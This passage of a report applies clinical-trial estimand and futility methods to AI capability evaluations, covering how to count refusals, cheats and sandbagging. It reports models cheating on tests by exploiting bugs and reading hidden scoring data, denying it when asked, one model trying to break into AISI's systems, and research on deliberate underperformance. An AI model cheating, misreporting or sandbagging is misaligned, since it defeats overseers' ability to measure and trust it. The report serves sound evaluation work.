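The evaluator can also treat the two events differently. Using the reruns for refusals but counting cheats as failures gives 39/95, or 41.1%. Whatever the evaluator chooses, the report should give the number of refusals (15) and cheats (10) as well as the percentage. ICH similarly suggests that a trial using the treatment policy strategy for additional medication could compare how many patients in each group took it.

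### Why a misuse test needs the answer without refusals

Refusals are a safeguard that attackers try to get around by rewording a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or, with access to the weights, training the refusals away. The developer of Model M is deciding whether to add safeguards. If it counts refusals as failures, the existing safeguards lower the score, and the low score becomes a reason not to add more. The developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, which is the hypothetical question.

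The answer to this question can be too high for a weak attacker. Someone with only a chat window may not get past every refusal, so the model's success rate for that person could be below 45.3%. The error is on the cautious side, and a separate test of the safeguards can measure it. That test should count refusals as they occur, because its purpose is to measure how well the product resists misuse.

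The evaluator also has to describe the scenario, since "if the model did not refuse" is as ambiguous as "if the patient does not take additional medication". Prompting, further training and direct changes to the weights can all suppress refusals, and each may affect the model's skill differently. Developers sometimes supply a suitable version. OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacks the usual restrictions.

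For cheating, the hypothetical answer is usually the right one as well. An attacker gains nothing from a scorer that wrongly reports a successful intrusion, so cheats that the scorer accepted should not count as successes. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating, and marking it as a failure assumes it could not. The best solution is to repair the environment and run the task again.

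### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, using its time-horizon measure, which expresses a model's ability as a task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most of its hundred or more tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of their successful attempts. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

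The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

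METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, it obtained hidden information about how its answer would be scored.

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Composite |
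| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Treatment policy |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | None of the five |

The first row follows METR's usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The second figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and the top of the third interval, 11,400 hours, equals more than five years.

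A hypothetical estimate would require new runs in an environment without the flaws, so none of the three figures qualifies. It should lie between 11.3 hours, which assumes that the model would have failed every run in which it cheated, and the figure above 270 hours, which assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them, but that range is too wide to be useful.

Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about as often as it solves, and for a strong model those are long ones. Short tasks that the model nearly always solves show that the horizon is longer than they are, but give little information about how much longer. This is why the third interval is so wide.

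The third calculation is not a principal stratum estimate, because it discards individual runs according to what happened in them. A principal stratum would consist of tasks on which the model would not cheat, and the evaluator would keep or drop each task as a whole. Under the third calculation, if the model cheats in two of the six runs at a task, the other four stay in, and they may be the runs in which honest work was going well. Each model would also keep a different set of runs, which would make comparisons between models unreliable. Even a proper principal stratum would be the wrong target here, because it would describe the model only on tasks where it is not inclined to cheat.

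METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on how well METR detected cheating and how it counted the cheating it found. The highest figure was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 71-hour figure and the upper part of the interval around 11.3 hours are also above that limit.

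METR believes that the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can influence a model's cheating rate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes a test environment designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. When cheats count as failures, such a line could raise a model's score without changing its ability.

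METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This judgement was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than a direct measurement. The scores came from the developer, a model that cheats on one set of tasks may cheat on others, and a long-term trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it.

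The counting rule had mattered much less seven months earlier, in the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, a factor of 1.4, and METR said the difference would not change its conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was more than 23.

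METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 also relied mainly on information from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's own capability measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks make long horizons easier to measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats.

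### Harm measured only on answered requests

Refusals cause a similar problem when evaluators rate how harmful a model's answers are. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. In one part of the test, which had 200 open-ended requests, another AI model rated how complete and usable each harmful answer was on a scale from 0 to 100. It could rate only the requests that the tested model had answered. The average rating is therefore conditional on the model answering, so a model that answers one request in a hundred can have the same average as a model that answers all of them.

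Jin and colleagues therefore always report the average rating, H, together with the share of requests the model did not answer, R. They also calculate an expected harm, (1 − R) × H, which is a composite strategy because it gives every unanswered request a score of zero.

Some models wrote a refusal, while others often returned a blank reply. Jin and colleagues think the blanks probably come from filters on the company's servers. To see how much the blanks matter, they recalculated expected harm as if each blank had been as harmful as the model's average answer. The table rounds their results to one decimal place.

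| Model | Refused in words | Blank | Average rating of answers | Expected harm, blanks as zero | Expected harm, blanks as average answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of all 12 models when blanks count as zero. When blanks count as average answers, it has higher expected harm than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-5.5 has the lowest. Counting blanks as zero describes what a customer receives through the company's interface, while counting them as average answers is closer to what someone might get if the company turned the filter off or an attacker bypassed it.

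The last column uses a hypothetical strategy for blanks and a composite strategy for refusals in words. Its weak point is the harm assumed for the blanks. A filter probably blocks the more dangerous requests, so the missing answers could have been more harmful than average. Some blanks may have been ordinary connection failures, which would make them missing data. The AI judge scored answers 18.4 points higher on average than three human experts did, so the ratings are better for ranking models than for judging absolute risk.

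### The case against conditional and hypothetical estimands

Fleming and colleagues, three of whom work in the FDA's Office of Biostatistics, think the guideline has encouraged bad choices of strategy. For a trial's main analysis, they favour unconditional estimands, which don't depend on what happens to patients after treatment starts. They would use the treatment policy strategy when patients stop treatment or take rescue medication, and a composite strategy for events like death. They would mostly confine the other three strategies to supporting analyses.

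One of their examples shows what can go wrong with conditional estimands. In it, 75% of patients are vigorous and 25% are frail, and doctors can't easily tell them apart at the start. The drug's only effect is to harm the frail patients, who quickly stop taking it. An analysis of patients while on treatment then misses this harm, because it compares a mostly vigorous drug group with a control group that still includes the frail patients.

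The effect can be large. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days at roughly 5 to 10 times the rate of patients who continued. The trial would have missed those events if it had stopped recording each patient's data when their treatment stopped.

This criticism applies almost unchanged to capability tests. Suppose two models each solve 75 easy tasks. The first also attempts 25 hard tasks and solves five, while the second refuses all 25. If the evaluator discards refusals, the first model scores 80% and the second 100%, although the first solved more tasks.

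Cancer researchers face the same problem as Jin and colleagues when they measure how long tumours stay smaller only in patients whose tumours shrank. Fleming and colleagues prefer to give the other patients a duration of zero. If a drug doubles both the share of patients who respond and the length of their responses, the average time in response quadruples across all patients but only doubles among responders. Expected harm in *FUSE* combines frequency and severity in the same way.

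Like Troxel and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues object that hypothetical estimands rest on assumptions nobody can test. They add that the scenarios behind these estimands often don't matter to real patients. For example, if patients with advanced liver disease must have access to transplants, it is unclear why anyone needs to know how a drug would perform without transplants.

Supporters of hypothetical estimands have in mind the patient who intends to take every dose, and ICH accepts that it may be important to know the effect without rescue medication. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* shows how to estimate such effects using methods from either causal inference or missing-data research. But these methods need assumptions about what would have happened to patients in a situation they were never in.

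An evaluator can often create that situation. Fleming and colleagues would rather change a trial's design than rely on assumptions, where possible. Many clinics don't offer transplants for alcoholic hepatitis, so investigators who want to know a drug's effect without transplants can run the trial at those clinics. Similarly, an evaluator can repair the environment and test a model that does not refuse. In the 100-run example, the nine and four extra successes were observed results.

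This still assumes that the modified model differs from the original only in its refusals. Further training might also have damaged or improved its skills. The evaluator can look for such changes by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Using the modified version for every run is also cleaner, because combined results from two versions would not exactly describe either one.

The objection about relevance supports asking the hypothetical question about refusals. Fleming and colleagues make an exception for scenarios that are likely to represent real conditions in the future, such as medical care after a war, if investigators can estimate the effect reliably. Attackers getting past refusals is a realistic scenario of this kind. An exhausted budget should still count as a failure, because it isn't realistic to assume that attackers have unlimited money.

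Their defence of randomisation carries over less well, because most capability tests have only one arm. Their warning about composite outcomes is more useful. They accept counting death as a bad outcome but oppose counting stopped treatment as one, partly because a drug that patients find easier to keep taking could then appear more effective. Similarly, if refusals count as failures, a developer can lower a model's measured capability by training it to refuse more often, even if it knows as much as before. Jin and colleagues make the same point about filters.

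For misuse tests, then, the case against conditional estimands is strong. The case against hypothetical estimands is weak when the evaluator can run the scenario, but much stronger when the evaluator has to guess the missing results, as in the last column of the *FUSE* table.

### An annex for Model M

The annex to Model M's test plan could read:

> When the model refuses, the target is its performance if it had not refused. All attempts therefore use a copy of the model with further training to stop refusals, and the report also states how often the original refuses. When the model cheats, the target is its performance in an environment without the flaw it exploited, so the evaluator repairs the flaw and repeats the attempt once. The report states how many attempts involved cheating and separately describes any escape from the test environment. An attempt that reaches its time or cost limit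 is a failure. If a tool fails, the evaluator repeats the attempt with a working tool, unless the model's own actions caused the failure, in which case the result stands. A crash that the model caused is a failure, while any other crash produces missing data and the evaluator repeats the attempt. When sandbagging is suspected, the target is performance if the model were trying to succeed, and the report describes any evidence that it was not.

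The evaluator can apply the rules on cheating and sandbagging only to the cases that somebody notices.

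## Estimating the target and testing the assumptions

After the evaluator has applied those rules, each elicitation method has a success rate, and the obvious estimate of the target is the highest one. This estimate tends to be too high because of luck, and it can also be too low if the evaluator missed a better method. A second set of tasks corrects for luck, but no calculation can correct for untried methods.

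### Luck in the best score

Suppose ten methods each have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tries each one on 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is about 37%. A single method would reach a 40% threshold by luck about 2% of the time, but at least one of the ten would do so about 19% of the time.

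Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers methods of unequal quality. It can be written as

expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error of a score and s is the standard deviation of the methods' true success rates. The factor κ depends on the number of methods, and is 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16.

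If the ten methods are equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is about 7 points. If their true rates instead vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the best score will average about 40%, but the true rate of the method that achieved it will average only 35%. The highest true rate among the ten will average about 37%, which is above 35% because the evaluator sometimes picks a method that isn't the best.

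The overstatement is smaller when the methods have some of their chance error in common. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all ten scores but doesn't change which method scores highest. If half the variance of the chance error is common to all the methods, the overstatement falls from 7 points to 5.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each model wrote four new versions at a time and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. When the models reused the same 16 tasks for every choice, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 other tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The two comparisons of agent software described earlier used 39 tasks from CORE-Bench and 33 cybersecurity challenges, so an evaluator who chose a method from results like those should expect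 its score to be noticeably too high.

Even a harmful change can pass this kind of selection. If a new prompt lowers success by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points, the prompt will still look better about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average 2.6 points. Harmful changes were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the version they were meant to replace.

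### Scoring on tasks the search never used

The remedy is to choose the method on one set of tasks and score it on another. Whichever of the ten equal methods wins on the first set, its expected score on the second is 30%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to keep the data separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

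- an exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing and improving methods
- an evaluation set with 20% to 30%, which evaluators do not look at until tuning is over

The International Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks usually matters more. If only 25 of 100 tasks are left for evaluation, a measured rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 48%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is above or below a 40% threshold. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 320 evaluation tasks. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

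The sets also have to differ in substance. If ten hacking tasks use the same simulated network and the evaluator tunes on five of them, the winning prompt may contain hints about that network. Assigning whole networks to one set or the other avoids this.

When tasks are scarce, an evaluator can split them repeatedly and average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called SIREN, which starts after the search for methods has finished. It repeatedly divides a separate pool of tasks in half, uses one half to weight the candidate methods and scores them on the other half. In tests of eleven language models on maths and law questions, the highest score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value.

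Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference value is a weighted average of the candidates. With the weights in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 5 points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average. An attacker would use the best candidate, so a misuse test should select the single best candidate in each split. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, but confidence intervals become less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In one simulation, the intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

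For a short fixed list, the evaluator does not need to pick the best method. If the upper 95% confidence limit for each of ten methods is below the threshold, the fixed-method target is probably below it too. This needs no correction for the number of methods, because the target depends only on the method that is truly best, and that method's upper limit will be too low only 5% of the time. Concluding that the target is above the threshold requires a stricter standard, such as a 99.5% lower limit for each method, because any of the ten could score high by chance.

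### The shortfall from untried methods

The methods an evaluator leaves out can affect the result far more than luck does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent program. The best public agent program known to use the same model solved 62.2%. This 29-point difference is about four times the overstatement in the example with ten equal methods. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

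Which error dominates depends on the target.

| Target | Effect of choosing and scoring on the same tasks | Effect of untried methods | Usual direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method | Too high | None, if the evaluator ran every listed method | Too high |
| Dated | Too high | Too low, by the unknown gap δ | Too low after a short search, but possibly too high after a long search on few tasks |
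| Any-method | Too high | Too low, by an amount that tests cannot limit | Too low |

For a dated or any-method target, it is better to remove the luck from the score and then add a margin for untried methods that the evaluator can defend. Leaving the luck in would be a poor substitute for that margin, because the size of the overstatement is unrelated to how much untried methods could add. The overstatement grows when there are fewer tasks, so a less careful test would get a larger allowance. In the example with ten equal methods, removing the luck changes the distance to a 40% threshold from 3 points to 10, and readers can then ask whether an untried method could add 10 points.

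### The UK institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, has standardised the way its teams run elicitation experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises its checklist under three headings: scientific rigour, knowledge sharing and craft. In the order in which an evaluator might use them, the main steps are:

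1. Establish a baseline, so that the experiment shows how much a new method adds. For Model M, this could be the published agent software with its standard prompt.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a pilot study.
4. Improve the method. Evaluators fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
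5. Prevent data leakage, and allow for differences between the tasks used for development and those used for testing.
6. Report both positive and negative results in a consistent format.

The International Network refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for more detail on the three-way split. It also asks them to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why. Readers need these records to know how many methods the evaluators tried, because a best score of 37% on the tuning tasks is weaker evidence if it is the best of ten methods than if only one was tried.

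AISI says it aims to uncover "the full range of what models can be used to achieve", which suggests an any-method target. But its evaluators can exhaust only the techniques they know, so the protocol estimates a dated target. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to compare attackers with different skills, expertise and computing power, so each kind of attacker has a separate dated target.

The protocol makes a large gap δ less likely. Records of failed improvements also give reviewers some evidence of how thorough the search was. But AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of its guidance as evolving norms. Two teams could therefore follow the checklist and still find different methods.

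### Sensitivity analysis and supplementary analysis

An estimate also depends on assumptions about the runs, and a sensitivity analysis varies these while keeping the estimand the same. ICH distinguishes this from a supplementary analysis, which gives further insight into the data, for instance by answering a different question. Supplementary analyses usually carry less weight. ICH prefers drug evaluators to change one assumption at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which one changed the result.

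For Model M, the distinction would work like this:

| Analysis | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every crashed run would have succeeded | Sensitivity | Same target, different assumption about missing data |
| Assume that some failures were deliberate | Sensitivity | Same target, different assumption about effort |
| Count refusals as failures | Supplementary | Measures willingness as well as ability |
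| Allow 20 attempts instead of ten | Supplementary | Changes what counts as success |
| Add a known method that the evaluator had left out | Depends on the target | Changes a fixed-method target, but tests an assumption behind an estimate of a dated one |

The last row shows why the target has to be defined first. A developer with a fixed-method target can reasonably treat a high score from an unlisted method as an estimate of a different target, but with a dated target, the same score shows that the original estimate was too low.

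Comparing METR's lowest and highest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol is a sensitivity analysis only if the target is the model's performance in a repaired environment.

### A tipping-point analysis

ICH's example of a sensitivity analysis is a tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a test of Model M ends with 30 successes in 95 scorable runs, or 31.6%, and the threshold is 40%. The target is how often the model would succeed if it were trying, did not refuse and could not cheat. The developer's conclusion that the model is below the threshold assumes that the other 65 runs were genuine failures.

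Reaching 40% requires 38 successes (0.4 × 95). The verdict would therefore change if the model was capable of succeeding in 8 of the 65 failed runs, or 12.3%. In the earlier example of 100 runs, which had the same totals when refusals and cheats counted as failures, reruns turned 13 of the 65 failures into successes, more than the 8 needed here.

If p is the measured success rate and T is the threshold, the share of failures that would have to hide real ability is

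(T − p) / (1 − p)

With a threshold of 40%, the formula gives these tipping points:

| Measured success rate | Share of failures that would have to hide real ability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 14.3% |
| 35% | 7.7% |
| 39% | 1.6% |

The evaluator can check the missing data separately. Suppose five further runs crashed. The result would be 30% if all five had failed and 35% if all five had succeeded. Both are below 40%, so the crashes alone could not change the verdict.

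The estimate could be below the threshold by chance. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 31.6% is about 22% to 41%, which includes the threshold. A developer who requires the whole interval to be below the threshold would have to call the result inconclusive, even without assuming any hidden ability. The tipping point of eight failures applies only if the rule compares the estimate itself with the threshold.

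A tipping point makes a disagreement more specific but doesn't settle it. Reviewers can read the 65 transcripts and judge whether eight of the failures look deliberate. If none do, reviewers still have to decide how strong that evidence is against deliberate failure.

### Assumptions that tests cannot settle

ICH suggests separating assumptions that data can test from those that data cannot. Evaluators can test some of the assumptions behind a capability estimate fairly well, for example by comparing the automatic scorer with human judgements, or by using harmless tasks to check whether training away refusals damaged the model's skills. It is much harder to test whether they detected all the cheating and whether the model was trying.

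Cheating is common enough for missed cases to matter. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI looked for cheating with an automated monitor, checked the monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and warned that its figures were lower bounds. If such a monitor catches 80% of the known cases and flags eight runs in a new test, the best guess is that ten runs involved cheating. But the 80% is based on cheating that people noticed, and the monitor may do worse on subtler cases.

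Undetected cheats count as successes, so they make the estimate for any one method too high. This can lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but it can't hide a dangerous level of skill that the method elicits. Undetected cheats do more harm when the evaluator is choosing between methods, because the method with the highest score may be the one that leads the model to cheat most. The evaluator may then discard a method that would have produced more successes without cheating. Scoring the chosen method on new tasks won't reveal the problem if those tasks allow the same cheats.

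Evaluators could detect some of this cheating by including a few deliberately unsolvable tasks in a secure environment. Any recorded success on them would have to be a cheat or a scoring error. AISI once created an unsolvable task by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

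No similar check can show that a model is trying, because a strong model could imitate a weak one, as in the partition-theory argument. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have since trained models that resist elicitation by further training. In December 2026, AISI researchers reported that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

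None of this shows that Model M is sandbagging, but finding no signs of sandbagging is less reassuring than it would be if the model were easy to monitor. The International Network warns that a model may recognise an evaluation without saying so, so a model's silence about the test is only weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested.

Sandbagging also limits what a tipping point can show. A tipping point at which 33% of failures hide real ability seems hard to reach if failures are isolated accidents, but a model that sandbags may do so on every dangerous task and could easily exceed it. The evaluator should therefore consider how likely the model is to underperform as a general policy, as well as how likely individual failures are to mislead.

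### Stating and defending the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Its premise is that developers' safety plans depend on an often unstated inference. Evaluators choose simpler tasks to stand in for a dangerous activity, try to get the model to do them, and treat the model's failure as evidence that it is safe to release.

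For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions that this inference requires:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute tasks could not do the dangerous one by another route.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous capability develops.

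Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the three assumptions when the concern is misuse, because evaluators need only do as well as the attackers. When the concern is a model acting on its own, evaluators must get close to the limit of what the model can do. They say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming that evaluators have done this, partly because the model might underperform strategically.

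Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so would help attackers. A developer that could not justify an assumption could still run the test and report the result, but should not draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. In this report's terms, the developer would have to replace a dated or any-method target with a fixed-method one.

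Regulators could go further and follow Barnett and Thiergart, who suggest stopping development, and some kinds of deployment, if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or the developer cannot justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want reviewers to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". ICH says, more mildly, that the combination of estimand and method "might not be acceptable for decision making" if sensitivity analysis cannot fully explore what happens when the assumptions fail.

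The case for disclosure is strong because writing down the assumptions takes little work compared with the evaluation itself, and unwritten assumptions are hard to challenge. The case for stopping development is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their rule could halt work on a high-risk model even if no test had found anything wrong. Supporters can argue that a developer who creates a serious risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Critics can respond that no developer could prove that a model is performing as well as it can, so a sufficiently strict reviewer could block any high-risk model, including one that would do no harm.

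A tipping-point analysis would give these reviewers something more definite to judge than whether elicitation was "adequate". Model M's developer could state that its verdict of "below" depends on fewer than eight of the 65 failures hiding real ability, and explain why it believes the number is that low. If the reviewers were not convinced, the developer could rerun the doubtful failures with a better method, or add the safeguards as though the model had reached 40%. Adding safeguards would be a reasonable response to an unresolved doubt about misuse, but less reassuring if the doubt were about a model acting on its own, because the safeguards might also depend on the model not hiding what it can do.

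## How the target determines when to stop

Model M's developer could answer doubtful reviewers by trying more elicitation methods, but there is always another prompt or agent program to try. An evaluator has to stop at some point, and whether stopping is justified depends on the target. Trial statisticians have formal rules for a similar decision, whether to stop a trial when a drug's early results are disappointing.

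### Futility stopping in clinical trials

Many large trials include interim looks, at which an independent committee examines the results so far. ICH's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) allows planners to set rules in advance for stopping a trial for futility, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show that the treatment works. Statisticians often judge futility by conditional power, the chance of a statistically significant benefit at the end of the trial, given the results so far and an assumed effect in the remaining patients. If conditional power falls below a boundary, usually 20% or less, the committee considers ending the trial.

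Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give a formula that can be written as

conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

where t is the share of the planned data already collected, z is the interim result in standard errors, θ is the average final result under the assumed effect (also in standard errors), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

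In their example, half the data are in and z is only 0.3. The planners had hoped for an effect that gives θ = 3. Conditional power is 36% if the remaining patients show that effect, so the trial continues. It is about 1% if they show only the effect seen so far (θ = 0.42), so the trial stops.

Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend calculating conditional power using the effect the planners originally assumed, because early estimates vary widely. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. If its committee reviews the data six times and stops the trial whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20%, that chance falls to 69%.

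This kind of error may have occurred in LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib. In March 2011 its monitoring committee recommended that enrolment stop, because conditional power under the current trend was 10.3%. Under the originally assumed effect, it would have been 62%. When investigators analysed the fuller data the next year, they found a statistically significant benefit.

*Stopping clinical trials early for futility* (Jitlal, Khan and colleagues, 2011) applied futility rules to ten finished cancer trials. Halfway through, the rules would have correctly stopped four of the five trials with no benefit, saving 4 to 40 months in three of them. But the rules could also have stopped all four trials with a moderate benefit at some point, and patients would then have lost a worthwhile treatment.

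### Conditional power needs an estimand

Conditional power is the chance of a particular final result, so it can't be calculated until the planners have chosen which effect to estimate. In the invented diabetes trial, with 100 patients in each group, the effect was 0.6 regardless of what rescue medication patients took, and would have been 0.9 if no rescue medication had been available. Suppose the committee reviews the data when half the patients have finished, and the interim estimates equal the true effects of 0.6 and 0.9. The regulator requires a final estimate of at least 0.7, and the estimate from each half of the trial has a standard error of 0.2.

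For the first estimand, the remaining half of the trial must produce an estimate of at least 0.8 to bring the average up to 0.7. That is one standard error above the true effect, so the chance of reaching it is about 16%. For the second estimand, the remaining half needs an estimate of only 0.5, which is two standard errors below the true effect, so the chance is about 98%. If the committee stops the trial when this chance falls below 20%, it would stop under the first estimand and continue under the second.

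LUME-Lung 2 had this mismatch. Its main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, as judged by central reviewers, but the interim analysis used the judgements of the patients' own investigators. The committee therefore had the conditional power for a variable other than the main outcome. Statisticians who re-examined the trial listed this mismatch and chance among several possible explanations for the reversal.

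In a similar case, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Biogen ended two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure, then announced six months later that one of them had met its main goal in the high-dose group. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* notes that the interim analysis pooled both trials, so poor results in one could lower the predicted chance of success for the other.

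Before ICH E9(R1), planners typically calculated power without considering how they would handle events such as rescue medication, or how common those events would be, according to *Assessing the Impact of Intercurrent Events on Power and Sample Size* (2026). They now have to settle these matters earlier. In its E20 draft, ICH asks planners to align a main analysis with each estimand and, if they intend to choose between estimands at an interim analysis, to specify every candidate beforehand.

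### From more patients to more methods

For a capability test, the counterpart of conditional power is the chance that more elicitation would raise the estimate above the threshold. To calculate this chance, the evaluator has to assume something about what the remaining work would find, and the target determines what that work is. For a fixed-method target, the remaining work is more runs of the same methods, much as the remaining patients in a trial come from the same population as the earlier ones. For the other two targets, it also includes untried methods, which may perform quite differently.

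A trial that stops too soon may deprive patients of a good drug, whereas a capability test that stops too soon may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. The boundary for dangerous capabilities should therefore usually be much lower than 20%, which would let an evaluator stop when there was nearly a one in five chance that further work would change the verdict.

### Fixed methods: stop when the estimate is precise enough

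For a success rate p and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus w, the evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

independent runs of each method. With p = 0.3 and w = 0.05, this gives 323 runs, each on a different task, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

The evaluator may need far fewer runs to reach a verdict. The table shows how many independent runs would put the whole interval below a 50% threshold for Model N, another invented model.

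| Measured success rate | Distance to the threshold | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 21 |
| 40% | 10 points | 93 |
| 45% | 5 points | 381 |
| 48% | 2 points | 2,398 |

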